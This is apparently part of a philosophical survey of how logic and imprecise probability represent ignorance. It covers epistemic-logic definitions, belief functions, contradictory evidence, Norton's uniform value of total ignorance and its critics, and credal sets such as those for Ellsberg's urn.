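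The smallest model of such ignorance has two worlds. A coin lands heads in one and tails in the other, and the agent considers both possible. This describes someone who has never seen the coin and someone who has watched a million tosses equally well. It also fits an agent with the support pair (0.9, 0.1), who strongly expects heads but cannot exclude tails. The model contains no weights, so ignorance has no degrees. Adding more worlds would not introduce them, because the definition requires only one world with heads and one with tails. Being ignorant whether A is therefore the same as being uncertain about A, whatever the reason.

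The two notions agree on some points. *A Logical Modeling of Severe Ignorance* (Bonzio, Fano and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a chess match between Magnus and Jan. A spectator is ignorant whether Magnus will win and ignorant whether Jan will win, but knows that they will not both win. Support pairs give the same result, since each player's victory can have the pair (0, 0) while "both will win" has (0, 1).

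### Ignorance of truths

Some philosophers define ignorance more broadly, as not knowing. But nobody can know a falsehood, so a person who knows that 1 + 1 is not 3 would then be ignorant of "1 + 1 = 3". Kubyshkina and Petrolo list several authors who reject this result. One way to avoid it is to make ignorance factive, meaning that an agent can be ignorant only of truths.

Logicians use the term "factive ignorance" for two different states. *A Hierarchical Characterization of Ignorance in Epistemic Logic* (Aldini, Graziani and Tagliaferri, 2023) uses it for any truth that the agent does not know, A ∧ ¬KA. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2021) used it more narrowly, for cases where A is true but is false in every other world that the agent considers possible. They now call this disbelieving ignorance. Their example is a woman who believes that her brother is in Rome when he is not.

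If the woman is certain, her support pair for "My brother is not in Rome" is (0, 1), and her ignorance in the triangle is 0. Her evidence could be the same if her brother were in Rome, but then she would not be factively ignorant. Factive ignorance therefore depends on whether her beliefs match the facts, while the support pair depends only on her evidence. Factive ignorance is also one-sided, because A and not-A cannot both be true and so no agent can be factively ignorant of both. An agent that lacks support for A and not-A, however, is equally ignorant about each. *Logics of False Belief and Radical Ignorance* (Fan, 2024) studies a related two-sided notion, radical ignorance, in which the agent believes the false answer to a question, whichever answer that is.

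The definition of disbelieving ignorance has odd consequences because it leaves out the actual world. On the usual reading, an agent that considers only the actual world possible knows everything. Under this definition, however, the agent is ignorant of every truth A, because there is no other world in which A could be true. Fan states formally that, in models where each world has access only to itself, "the agent is ignorant of A" is equivalent to A. The definition also misclassifies an undecided agent in the two-world coin model. If the coin has landed heads, the only other world is the one with tails, so the agent counts as believing "tails".

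Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo (2025), in *Ignorance as an excuse, formally*, address a different gap. The definition cannot distinguish an agent that believes A to be false from one that has never thought about A, because every sentence is either true or false in an ordinary possible world. They therefore allow worlds in which A is neither true nor false. An agent is then ignorant of A if A is true but is false or has no truth value in every other world the agent considers.

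They aim to describe the kind of ignorance that fully excuses an action. In an example from the philosopher Rik Peels, a father is blameless when he gives his daughter chocolate with no reason to suspect that a stranger has poisoned it. If he had heard on the news that someone was poisoning chocolate in the neighbourhood and had noticed that the bar was open, he would be partly to blame, although he still would not know that it was poisoned. A support pair can represent this difference, because the news gives some support to "The chocolate is poisoned". But a father who has never thought of poison and one who has thought of it and found no evidence either way could both have the support pair (0, 0).

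### Not understanding the sentence

Bonzio and colleagues call an agent severely ignorant when it cannot even think of the relevant possibilities. In 1859, Charles Darwin knew that offspring inherit traits from their parents but had no idea how. They conclude that a sentence describing the mechanism was neither true nor false in any scenario Darwin could imagine. They do not consider him severely ignorant of the "missing links" between species, because he knew how to look for them among fossils, even though he could not find them.

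Their logic has three truth values: true, false and indeterminate. It is based on weak Kleene logic, in which the third value is infectious, so that a compound sentence is indeterminate if any part of it is. An agent is severely ignorant of A if A is indeterminate in every world the agent considers possible. This gives severe ignorance quite different rules from the other two notions:

| | Ignorant whether | No support either way | Severely ignorant |
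|---|---|---|---|
| Does ignorance about A imply ignorance about not-A? | yes | yes | yes |
| Does ignorance about A and about B imply ignorance about "A and B"? | no | no | yes |
| Does ignorance about A imply ignorance about "A or B"? | no | no | yes |
| Does ignorance about A imply ignorance about "A or not-A"? | no | no | yes |

The third row fails for the first two notions when the agent knows B. For example, someone who knows that their aunt went to dinner also knows that she went to dinner or to the cinema, even with no evidence about the cinema. The last row gives the clearest test, since an agent with no evidence about a coin still gives full support to "The coin will land heads or it will not". A severely ignorant agent does not accept even that sentence, because it does not understand what the sentence is about.

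Because indeterminacy is infectious, an agent who is severely ignorant of A is also severely ignorant of "A and B" for any unrelated B, which Bonzio and colleagues concede is odd. They also list as a law that an agent severely ignorant of "A or B" must be severely ignorant of A or of B. Under their definition, this fails if there are two accessible worlds, with A indeterminate only in the first and B only in the second. The disjunction is then indeterminate in both worlds, but neither A nor B is.

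Kubyshkina and Petrolo represent understanding separately from truth. Each sentence has a topic, and the agent grasps some topics and not others. An agent is ignorant whether A if it does not grasp the topic of A, or if it considers both a world with A and a world without A possible. They adapt an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker about William III of England. William knew that England could avoid a war with France, but he had no concept of nuclear war. Consider two sentences:

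- England can avoid a war with France.
- England can avoid a war with France, and either it can avoid a nuclear war with France or it cannot.

The second adds only a tautology to the first, so the two are logically equivalent, yet William was ignorant of the second but not the first.

Neither objection calculus nor belief functions can represent this, because both treat equivalent sentences alike. A belief function also needs a list of possible answers before it can assign any weight. William could not have listed nuclear war as a possibility, so he had no support pair for it. An agent at (0, 0), by contrast, can list the possible answers but has no evidence about which is correct.

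### Not knowing that one is ignorant

An agent may also fail to realise that it is ignorant. Rumsfeld ignorance takes its name from the former US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld, who spoke of "unknown unknowns". Fan (2025), in *Axiomatizing Rumsfeld Ignorance*, builds on definitions by the philosopher Kit Fine. If IA stands for "the agent is ignorant whether A", then

Rumsfeld ignorance about A: IA ∧ ¬K(IA)

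Second-order ignorance about A: I(IA)

A small change to the two-world coin model gives an example of an agent who is ignorant without knowing it. Suppose a woman vaguely remembers a coin landing tails. If it did land tails, her memory is genuine and she knows the result, so she considers only the tails world possible. If it landed heads, her memory is false, and she considers both worlds possible. In fact it landed heads. She is therefore ignorant of whether it landed heads, but she doesn't know that she is ignorant, because for all she knows she is in the tails world, where she knows the result.

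Fine assumes that only truths can be known and that an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. Under these assumptions, Rumsfeld ignorance and second-order ignorance always occur together, and no agent can know that it is in this state. If an agent knew "I am ignorant whether A, and I do not know that I am", it would know the first half, which would make the second half false, and a falsehood cannot be known. An agent with second-order ignorance is therefore ignorant about that as well, and so on without end. Fine calls this the "black hole of ignorance", as Bonzio and colleagues report.

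Fan shows that Rumsfeld ignorance adds nothing new to the logic of "ignorant whether" under these definitions, because it is equivalent to

IA ∧ (I(IA) ∨ I(A → IA))

Rumsfeld ignorance can be defined in terms of "ignorant whether", so anyone who has axioms for "ignorant whether" can translate them into axioms for Rumsfeld ignorance. Fan attributes this to using the same worlds to determine both whether the agent is ignorant and whether it knows that it is. Fan instead uses a second set of worlds to determine whether the agent knows it is ignorant. This set includes all the worlds in the first set and possibly others, so the agent must meet a stricter standard to recognise its ignorance. Rumsfeld ignorance can then no longer be defined in terms of "ignorant whether", and Fan supplies axioms for the two together.

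A support pair for A does not specify whether the agent is aware of its own position on A. The medical expert who could not give Darwiche any probabilities knew that the evidence was missing, but another expert with the same evidence might have felt sure of the probabilities.

### Contradictory evidence

The triangle of support pairs assumes that no part of the evidence supports both A and not-A, but real sources sometimes contradict themselves. Bílková, Frittella and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic*, describe a database that lists Tom's birthday as both 29 February and 1 March but does not record whether he likes apple pie. Belnap–Dunn logic suits this kind of source because it allows four possibilities for each sentence: the agent has been told only that it is true, only that it is false, both, or neither. In this logic, unlike in classical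 logic, a contradiction does not imply every other sentence.

Bílková and colleagues combine this logic with belief functions. The total weight of the evidence is still 1, but it now has four parts: weight that supports only A, only not-A, both, or neither. Support for A and support for not-A are

s = (only A) + (both)

t = (only not-A) + (both)

The weight that supports both counts twice, so s and t can add up to as much as 2. The pairs fill a whole square, with the new corner at (1, 1), instead of just the triangle. The shortfall becomes

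1 − s − t = (neither) − (both)

and can be negative. Four pairs illustrate the possibilities:

| Evidence about A | Support for A and for not-A | 1 − s − t |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 1 |
| One-sided | (0.6, 0) | 0.4 |
| Balanced | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| Contradictory | (0.9, 1) | −0.9 |

In the possible-worlds account, all four agents are alike as long as they consider both A and not-A possible.

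The last pair comes from a version of Zadeh's two-doctor example in which each diagnosis also counts as evidence against the other two. Support for meningitis is 0.9, all from the first doctor. Support against it is 1, because the second doctor puts all the weight on other diagnoses. Concussion gets the same pair. Each doctor gives a tumour 0.1, so its pair is (0.19, 0.99).

The agent keeps the contradictions, whereas Dempster's rule discards them and Yager's turns them into ignorance. It can then see that the doctors disagree far more about meningitis and concussion than about the tumour. Bílková and colleagues suggest that the agent should investigate further if s and t add up to less than 1, and look into the question again if they add up to more than 1, because something was wrong with the earlier investigation.

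Keeping the contradictions also changes what plausibility means. If the plausibility of A is still 1 − t, meningitis has a belief of 0.9 but a plausibility of 0. Plausibility is then no longer an upper limit on belief, and the gap between them no longer measures ignorance.

The agent also can't always tell from the two numbers whether evidence is missing. Suppose that half of the weight supports both A and not-A, and the other half supports neither. The missing and contradictory evidence cancel out, so the pair is (0.5, 0.5), the same as for a coin that has landed heads in exactly half of a million tosses. To tell the two cases apart, the agent needs a third number, its support for "A and not-A", which is 0.5 in the first case and 0 for the coin.

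### Suspending judgement

Philosophers often count any agent that accepts neither A nor not-A as suspending judgement. Jane Friedman (2013) argues in *Suspended Judgment* that suspending judgement requires more than this. Cavemen had no beliefs about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they were not suspending judgement, because they could not understand the question. Understanding the question is not enough either. Most people have no belief about whether Charles de Gaulle walked along the Seine on 24 July 1967, but hardly any of them have suspended judgement about it. Matthew McGrath similarly notes that rocks believe nothing but are not neutral.

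Friedman argues that suspending judgement requires an attitude of its own, one that expresses indecision. Having no belief either way is not enough, even if the agent has considered the question. In Friedman's example, a man starts to wonder whether his mother once sat on the jury in a bank robbery trial, but before he gets far, a plumber arrives to fix his shower and he forgets about the question. He hasn't suspended judgement, because he has only stopped thinking about it. Another person suspends judgement on the same question when they consider it, realise that they have no relevant evidence and conclude that they have no idea.

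In *suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, Friedman (2024) argues that the object of suspended judgement is a question, not a proposition. People suspend judgement about *whether* grass is green, but nobody suspends judgement *that* grass is green. Someone who lacks the concept of sulphur can also suspend judgement about what the earth's core is made of, even though they cannot have an attitude to every possible answer. This is another difference from belief functions, which require a complete list of possible answers.

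Friedman's further claim, that suspending judgement involves an interest in the answer, is more controversial. McGrath objects that a person may find the current evidence too messy and put the question aside until better evidence arrives next year. This person has suspended both judgement and inquiry. Friedman answers that the interest resembles curiosity, which a person can have without acting on it. This answer works for someone who plans to return to the question, but it is less convincing for someone who thinks briefly about de Gaulle's walk, decides there is no way to tell and does not care.

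On either view, an agent that has never considered A can lack support for both A and not-A without suspending judgement. Even if total ignorance is a good reason to suspend judgement, an agent can have that reason and not act on it.

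## Is total ignorance the same state for every proposition?

An agent with no evidence about A has the support pair (0, 0), whatever A is. Norton argues that a single degree of support, written I, can replace the pair. An agent that is totally ignorant about a topic gives I to every contingent proposition about it. "Horse 1 will win" gets I, and so does "horse 1, horse 2 or horse 3 will win". Tautologies keep the highest degree of support, and contradictions keep the lowest. Norton prefers a single value because Bel(A) = 0 can mean either ignorance or disbelief, while I always means ignorance.

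The framework behind this value comes from Norton's *Probability Disassembled* (2007). Its degrees of support need not be numbers, and it has no rule for adding them. An agent can only compare them, under three conditions:

- If one degree is at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, the first is at least as high as the third. Two degrees that are each at least as high as the other are equal.
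- Contradictions have the lowest degree and tautologies have a higher one, which no other proposition exceeds.
- If A entails B, then B has at least as much support as A. This condition is called monotonicity.

Norton describes the degrees as only partly ordered, which would allow pairs that an agent cannot compare, but his formal summary adds that any two degrees are comparable. The derivations of I do not need this assumption, because they use only equalities and comparisons that follow from monotonicity.

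### Relisting the options

Norton's first derivation starts from Keynes's example of a man who comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. Nothing favours any of the three, so each has the same support, I. If Ireland and Great Britain are combined into the British Isles, nothing favours either of the two remaining options, so both have the same support, J. France is an option in both cases, so I and J are equal, and the British Isles also have support I.

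With probabilities, this reasoning gave France both 1/3 and 1/2. Here it produces no contradiction, because support for the British Isles need not equal the sum of the support for Ireland and Great Britain. An agent can merge options in this way into any group that leaves out at least one option, so every contingent proposition that the original list can express has support I.

The derivation treats a list of three options and a list of two as equally good, but someone might find a reason to prefer one. Norton accepts that this makes the derivation less secure, and gives a second one that does not compare lists of different lengths.

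### Swapping each proposition with its negation

Someone is waiting for a coded message about two things that may both be true, "land" and "sea". Together they allow four combinations, and a message can pick out any set of these, which makes 16 possible messages including the tautology and the contradiction. Two code books number the messages from 1 to 16. Each number stands in Book B for the negation of what it stands for in Book A. Four of the messages are enough to show how the argument works:

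| Message | Number in Book A | Number in Book B |
|---|---|---|
| not-land and sea | 3 | 14 |
| sea | 6 | 11 |
| not-sea | 11 | 6 |
| land or not-sea | 14 | 3 |

The recipient knows nothing about the subject. The recipient assumes that Book A is in use and decides how strongly to believe what each numbered message would say. The recipient then learns that Book B is in use, so number 6 means "not-sea" instead of "sea". Norton argues that a sufficiently ignorant recipient has no reason to change the degree of belief attached to number 6. "Sea" and "not-sea" must therefore have equal support. By the same reasoning about number 3, "not-land and sea" and "land or not-sea" must also have equal support.

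Monotonicity connects the two pairs. Writing [A] for the support for A:

1. "Not-land and sea" entails "sea", so [not-land and sea] ≤ [sea].
2. The change of books gives [sea] = [not-sea].
3. "Not-sea" entails "land or not-sea", so [not-sea] ≤ [land or not-sea].
4. The change of books gives [land or not-sea] = [not-land and sea].

The chain ends where it began, so support cannot have risen at any step, and all four messages have the same support.

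The argument works for any two contingent propositions if one entails the other. "Land and sea" entails both "land" and "sea", so all three have the same support, even though neither "land" nor "sea" entails the other. If two propositions cannot both be true, each entails the other's negation, so they also have the same support. All 14 contingent messages therefore have the value I.

This leaves open whether ignorance about land and sea has the same value as ignorance about a horse race. Norton argues that it does if the two topics are independent in a weak sense, meaning that merely learning that the outcomes of one topic are possible does not change the support for anything in the other. An agent ignorant about both topics together has a single value for the combined topic, and by the independence assumption each topic already had that value. Two topics that are not independent of each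 other still share a value if some third topic is independent of both.

### Why I does not behave like a probability

In *Disbelief as the Dual of Belief* (2007), Norton represents total ignorance, I, by an arbitrary number strictly between 0 and 1. The number has no meaning by itself, so 0.2 works as well as 0.5, as long as every contingent proposition gets the same number.

The paper also generalizes the swap with negations. Every measure of belief m has a dual M, a measure of disbelief, defined by M(A) = m(not-A). For a fair die, belief in "two" is 1/6 and disbelief in it is 5/6. Belief adds up across "or" when the propositions exclude each other, while disbelief adds up across "and" when at least one of the propositions must be true. For example, "even" means "not one, and not three, and not five". Disbelief in each part is 1/6, so disbelief in "even" is 1/2.

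Complete ignorance, on Norton's definition, is the state in which belief and disbelief agree about every contingent proposition:

m(A) = M(A) = m(not-A)

A probability function can satisfy this only if there are just two possibilities, such as heads and tails, each with probability 1/2. With more possibilities, the halves add up to more than 1, as in the horse race. A single coin toss is therefore a poor test of whether ignorance is a probability, because it has only two possibilities.

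I is not additive either. If "horse 1 will win" and "horse 2 will win" both have support I, so does "horse 1 or horse 2 will win". If support were additive, I would have to equal twice itself. Only 0 does, and 0 is the support assigned to contradictions.

Norton also describes I as resistant to Bayesian updating, which divides the value of "A and E" by the value of E. Let A be "horse 1 will win" and E be "the track is wet". Both "A and E" and E have the value I, so dividing one by the other would give A a value of 1. The same calculation would give not-A a value of 1, so the agent would be certain of both A and not-A.

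### Is anyone that ignorant?

Both derivations require an agent that knows very little. For example, after the first witness, the museum investigator has more support for "an employee did it" than for "the guard did it", so the two propositions cannot have the same value.

Someone might also object that an agent should apply the principle of indifference only to the most detailed list of options. Norton answers in *Why Not Bayes*, a chapter of his book *The Material Theory of Induction*, that the agent may not know which list is the most detailed. There may not even be one, since an agent can keep dividing a range of numbers into smaller ranges forever. His general strategy is to take away knowledge until the agent has no reason to treat the options differently.

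The code books raise a harder problem, because changing books makes two differences that a recipient who knows logic can notice. First, it swaps "not-land and sea", which is true in one of the four combinations of truth values for "land" and "sea", with "land or not-sea", which is true in three. Second, it reverses entailment. "Not-land and sea" entails "sea", but the negation of "sea" entails the negation of "not-land and sea". Norton already makes an exception for tautologies and contradictions, which changing books would also swap, because he assumes that the recipient knows logic.

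Suppose we allow only relabellings that preserve entailment. These can shuffle the four combinations, so "sea" and "not-sea", each true in two of them, still have equal support. But no such relabelling turns a message true in one combination into one true in three. The last step of the four-step chain therefore fails, and "sea" and "not-land and sea" need not have the same support.

Norton answers objections about counting by arguing that the count depends on the list. In the glass of wine and water, "more water than wine" covers one range or two, depending on which ratio the agent divides into ranges, and the agent has no reason to prefer either ratio. This addresses the difference between one combination and three, but not entailment, which is the same on every list. However little the recipient knows about the world, "sea" is true whenever "not-land and sea" is true, but not vice versa.

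### Physical systems without probabilities

Norton also argues that the value I does not have to come from anyone's ignorance, because the facts about some physical systems warrant it. *Indeterministic Physical Systems*, a later chapter of the same book, describes several. In one of them, a point mass rests on top of a frictionless dome. At a distance r from the top, measured along the surface, the dome has dropped by

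h = (2/3g) r^(3/2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This shape gives the mass an outward acceleration of √r, which is 0 at the top. Newton's laws therefore allow the mass to stay there for ever. But they also allow it to stay until any time T and then slide off in any direction, with r = (t − T)⁴/144 at each later time t. Nothing sets it off, and the laws give no probability to any value of T.

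The law of radioactive decay might seem to fill the gap. It says that the probability of an event by time T is

P(T) = 1 − e^(−T/τ)

where τ is a constant that sets how soon the event is likely to happen. If τ is a millisecond, the mass has a 99.9 percent chance of moving within 7 milliseconds. If τ is a thousand years, it has a 0.1 percent chance of moving within a year. Newton's laws provide no value of τ, so anyone who chooses one is adding to the physics. An even spread over all times does without τ, but its total is infinite instead of 1. It would also make motion in the first two seconds twice as likely as motion in the first second, which the laws do not say either.

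Norton concludes that the physics warrants only three values: impossible, possible and necessary. These correspond, respectively, to the lowest degree, the degree I and the highest degree. An outcome is necessary if the evidence entails it, impossible if the evidence contradicts it, and possible otherwise. No possible outcome is more possible than another.

These systems are idealised, as Norton grants, and small adjustments to the dome would remove its indeterminism. He replies that a universal logic of evidence should also cover imaginary systems, as deductive logic does. He also gives examples from current physics, such as white holes, which are black holes reversed in time. Anything that can fall into a black hole could come out of a white hole, and general relativity assigns no probabilities to what might come out.

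The philosopher Richard Dawid objects that if someone watched a hundred domes and the mass on each began to move after exactly 16.8 seconds, it would be natural to expect the same of the next dome. Norton compares this to a roulette wheel that lands on black 20 times in a row. A gambler who is sure that the wheel is working properly should regard the run as a coincidence, and one who is not sure may suspect a fault. Likewise, the observer should either expect nothing about the next dome or suspect that Newton's laws are not the whole story.

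The comparison helps Norton less than it seems to. The gambler becomes suspicious because the run has a probability of about one in a million. But for the domes, a hundred starts at 16.8 seconds have the same support, I, as any other pattern. An observer who followed only Norton's logic would have no reason to find the pattern strange and therefore none to doubt the physics.

### Should a disjunction have more support than its parts?

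Norton's best argument against giving a disjunction more support than its disjuncts is that doing so can turn ignorance into near certainty. He calls this mistake the "inductive disjunctive fallacy" in *Cosmic Confusions* (2010). In *Why Not Bayes*, he finds it in the philosopher Peter van Inwagen's argument about why there is anything at all. Only one possible world has nothing in it, but infinitely many have something. If we spread probability roughly evenly over them all, the empty world gets probability 0. Norton objects that someone who began with no evidence about which world is actual cannot have learned this just by counting worlds. On his account, "there is something" and "there is nothing" both get the value I, so they have equal support.

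Eva accepts that Norton's proposal is consistent but considers it irrational. Eva uses an example from Bas van Fraassen, in which a factory makes identical cubes with sides no longer than 2 feet. The area of a face is therefore at most 4 square feet. Norton's agent is equally confident that the area is between 1 and 2 square feet and that it is between 1 and 4. Suppose that it can have one of two gambles:

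- The first is free and pays $1,000,000 if the area is between 1 and 2.
- The second costs some small amount and pays $1,000,000 if the area is between 1 and 4.

Eva assumes that an agent that is equally confident in two propositions should pay nothing to swap a gamble on one for a gamble on the other. Such an agent, given a free gamble that wins a million dollars if an area falls in one range, would refuse to pay even a cent to swap it for a gamble with the same prize on a range three times as wide, although it has no evidence against the areas it is giving up.

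Norton could reject the assumption about gambles. The second gamble pays whenever the first does, and sometimes when the first does not, so even an agent with no evidence about the area has a reason to pay a little for it. If I measures only evidence, the two propositions can have equal support while the gambles differ in value. But Norton also assumes that degrees of belief match degrees of support, so his agent is as confident of the narrow range as of the wide one. It is hard to explain why such an agent would pay for the wider range unless it thought that range was more likely to contain the true area.

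### Eva's alternative

Eva's solution is to drop the requirement that an agent be able to compare every pair of propositions. An agent with no evidence about a list of options should judge no option more plausible than another and no two equally plausible.

Unlike equality, a lack of comparison does not carry over from one pair to the next. The agent compares neither "1 to 2" nor "1 to 4" with "0 to 1", but it can still judge "1 to 4" more plausible than "1 to 2".

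Eva proves that it must do so, given monotonicity and one further condition. If the agent is at least as confident in q as in p, it must be at least as confident in not-p as in not-q. Eva's theorem is that a totally ignorant agent then ranks q at least as high as p only if p entails q. For contingent propositions, the proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose that the agent ranks q at least as high as p, although p does not entail q.
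2. By the further condition, it ranks not-p at least as high as not-q.
3. "p and not-q" entails not-q, so by monotonicity the agent ranks not-q at least as high as "p and not-q".
4. It therefore ranks not-p at least as high as "p and not-q".
5. But "p and not-q" is possible, and it belongs with not-p on a list of mutually exclusive options ("p and q", if that is possible, is the third). The agent has no evidence about this list, so it should not compare the two.

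The ignorant agent's ordering therefore contains only the rankings that logic requires. In the code book example, "sea" ranks above "not-land and sea", but the agent does not compare "sea" with "land" or with "not-sea". There is still only one state of total ignorance, as Norton wanted, but it no longer gives every contingent proposition the same value.

Van Inwagen's argument also fails here. "There is something" does not follow from "there is nothing", so the agent does not compare them, however many worlds contain something.

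### Ten chests and one treasure

Filomeno, in *Suspension of judgment, non-additivity, and additivity of possibilities*, looks for a position between Norton's and the standard one. In the paper's example, Indiana Jones faces ten chests and knows only that one contains a treasure. The principle of indifference gives each chest a credence of 0.1. Filomeno instead starts from the view that Indiana should suspend judgement about where the treasure is, because nothing justifies so precise a credence, but argues that he should still be more confident that the treasure is in any larger group of chests than in any smaller one.

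Adding a third chest to chests 1 and 2 cannot make Indiana's guess worse, and it may make it better. This contradicts equal confidence. Suppose Indiana is equally confident in chests 1–2 and chests 3–10, and also in chests 1–3 and chests 4–10. Chests 1–3 must rank above chests 1–2, so chests 4–10 must rank above chests 3–10. But chests 3–10 include all of chests 4–10 and one more, so they cannot rank lower.

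Filomeno points out that people who suspend judgement can avoid the problem by denying that they are equally confident in the two groups, since they may have no degree of confidence in either. Norton cannot easily give this reply, because both of his derivations depend on treating the values as equal. Someone who gives it holds a view closer to Eva's.

Filomeno compares groups that do not overlap by using rules for making decisions without probabilities. Suppose that one path leads to chests 1–2 and another to chests 3–10. Favouring the first path would be a mistake in eight of the ten possible cases, and favouring the second would be a mistake in two. Comparing only the worst cases cannot separate the two beliefs, since either might be wrong. The leximin rule breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst cases, then the third-worst, and so on. Here it favours the second path, because the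 third-worst case is a mistake for the first path and a success for the second. Suspending judgement about the paths remains the most cautious option, since it is never wrong.

The mathematician John Milnor proposed that possible cases with the same consequences should count as one, an axiom that would block this argument. The eight chests on the second path would then be a single case, as would the two on the first, and the paths would tie under leximin. Filomeno replies that the axiom suits only total ignorance, in which an agent does not know what the real possibilities are. Indiana knows the possibilities but has no evidence about which is true, a state the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls classical ignorance.

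The four approaches give different verdicts on the chests:

| | Chest 1 and chest 2 | Chest 1 and chests 1–2 | Chest 1 and chests 5–7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence of 0.1 for each chest | equal | chests 1–2 higher | chests 5–7 higher |
| Norton's value I | equal | equal | equal |
| Eva's ordering | no comparison | chests 1–2 higher | no comparison |
| Filomeno's rule | no comparison | chests 1–2 higher | chests 5–7 higher |

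Filomeno's rule comes close to giving each chest a credence of 0.1. If Indiana also judged groups of the same size equally likely, only the uniform probability function would fit his ordering. Filomeno stresses that Indiana need not make this judgement, and that the ordering would not justify a precise credence even if he did.

The rule still depends on what Indiana counts. If chests 1 and 2 had five compartments each and the others had one, the first path would lead to ten compartments and the second to only eight. Indiana would then favour the first path if he counted compartments, although he would favour the second if he counted chests. Filomeno avoids the problem by assuming that the situation fixes the real possibilities, but the treasure could really be in any compartment, just as it could be in any chest. Comparing chest 1 with chests 1–2 does not have this problem, because the larger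 group contains everything in the smaller one however Indiana counts.

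## How do vacuous and imprecise probabilities represent ignorance?

Norton's value I and Eva's ordering both dispense with probabilities. Another approach keeps them and represents an agent's state of belief with a set of probability functions, called a credal set. Philosophers often compare a credal set to a committee in which each function represents one member's opinions. The agent holds only the opinions that all the members share.

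### Lower and upper probabilities

In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone about to draw a marble can adopt every probability function that fits this description. They all give red a probability of 1/3, but blue can have any probability from 0 to 2/3.

The lower probability of A, written L(A), is the lowest value that any function in the credal set gives A. The upper probability, U(A), is the highest. If the values approach a limit without reaching it, L or U is that limit. Each function's probabilities for A and not-A add up to 1, so a function that gives A the lowest probability gives not-A the highest. Therefore

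U(A) = 1 − L(not-A)

which is also how plausibility is related to belief in the theory of belief functions. The bounds for Ellsberg's urn are as follows:

| Proposition | L | U | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The marble is red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| The marble is blue | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| The marble is blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

The person is unsure about all three propositions, but the bounds differ only for blue, where the proportion is unknown.

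Credal sets can also distinguish ignorance from disbelief. In *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, Benétreau-Dupin (2014) considers the claim that Shakespeare's play *The Tempest* has exactly 16,633 words. If someone finds 20,000 lengths equally plausible, the principle of indifference gives the claim a probability of 1/20,000. They might give an equally low probability to the claim that Shakespeare wrote the screenplay of *Forbidden Planet*, a 1956 film adaptation of the play, but they have strong evidence against that claim and none about the exact number of words. A credal set can give both claims a lower probability of 0 while giving only the screenplay claim an upper probability close to 0.

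### Walley's case for the vacuous set

An agent that knows only what the possibilities are has no evidence that excludes any probability function, so it can adopt all of them. The resulting credal set is vacuous, meaning that every contingent proposition has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1, because some functions assign it 0 and others assign it 1.

The statistician Peter Walley considers a bag of marbles whose contents are unknown. Someone predicting the colour of the next marble may not be able to list the possible colours. Walley argues that inferences from observations should not depend on which list the person uses. Objective Bayesian methods, which choose a single starting probability function by a formal rule such as indifference, do not meet this requirement.

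Giang (2012), in *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief*, describes two principles that Walley proposed for total ignorance:

- Symmetry: all the options on a list are equally plausible.
- Embedding: the plausibility of a proposition does not depend on which list it appears on.

Together, embedding and symmetry allow only the vacuous bounds of 0 and 1. Suppose that "red" has a lower probability of α. In a list of n colours that includes red, embedding keeps the lower probability of red at α, and symmetry gives every other colour the same value. Each function in the credal set must then give at least α to each of n mutually exclusive options, so nα cannot exceed 1. Since the list can be as long as we like, α must be 0. In the list of just "red" and "not red", symmetry gives "not red" a lower probability of 0 too, so the upper probability of "red" is 1 − 0 = 1. If the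 number of colours is limited, merging colours gives the same result, by Smets's argument for belief functions.

Giang compares these principles with conditions that the economists Leonid Hurwicz and Kenneth Arrow placed on choices under ignorance in the early 1950s. Statisticians still use the principles to judge new methods. For example, *A New Method for Multinomial Inference using Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2024) supports one method by noting that it satisfies symmetry, embedding and Walley's requirement about lists.

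Walley's argument will not persuade everyone who defends a single probability. White, for instance, denies that the evidence about Keynes's countries could be symmetric on both lists, and so would not accept symmetry and embedding together. For someone who accepts both principles, vacuous probabilities remove the paradox, because France has the bounds 0 and 1 whether the alternative is the British Isles or Great Britain and Ireland.

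### Credal sets and belief functions

The vacuous credal set's lower and upper probabilities for each proposition equal the belief and plausibility that the vacuous belief function gives it. More generally, every belief function gives the lower probabilities of some credal set. That set contains every probability distribution we can get by dividing each mass among the answers it covers.

In the museum theft, the first witness's testimony puts a mass of 0.6 on {guard, curator} and 0.4 on all three suspects. The probability that an employee did it is 0.6 if the whole 0.4 goes to the visitor and 1 if none of it does. These two values are the proposition's belief and plausibility. The guard's probability can be anywhere from 0 to 1, because the guard could receive all of the mass or none of it.

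The reverse does not hold, because some credal sets have lower probabilities that no belief function can match. Dorr (2023), in *Does non-measurability favour imprecision?*, gives one condition that every belief function meets:

L(A or B) ≥ L(A) + L(B) − L(A and B)

As Dorr notes, Walley argued that rational lower credences need not meet it. Pearl's sandwich, where Peter guesses "ham" if a fair coin lands heads and "turkey" if it lands tails, shows why. An agent that knows nothing about the sandwich can adopt one probability function for each probability x of ham, from 0 to 1, and treat the coin as fair and independent in all of them. The propositions then have these probabilities:

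| Proposition | Probability | L |
|---|---|---|
| A: the coin lands heads | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B: Peter is right | x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A and B: heads, and the sandwich is ham | x/2 | 0 |
| A or B: anything except tails with ham | 1 − x/2 | 1/2 |

The condition requires L(A or B) to be at least 1/2 + 1/2 − 0 = 1, but L(A or B) is only 1/2. A credal set can therefore represent Pearl's example, but a belief function cannot.

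### Missing evidence and conflicting evidence

A belief function and a credal set can give A the same lower and upper bounds, but those bounds can mean different things. For a belief function, the gap between the bounds is the mass that the evidence commits to neither A nor not-A. For a credal set, the gap is the difference between the lowest and highest probabilities that the set's members give A, which can be large even if the agent has plenty of evidence.

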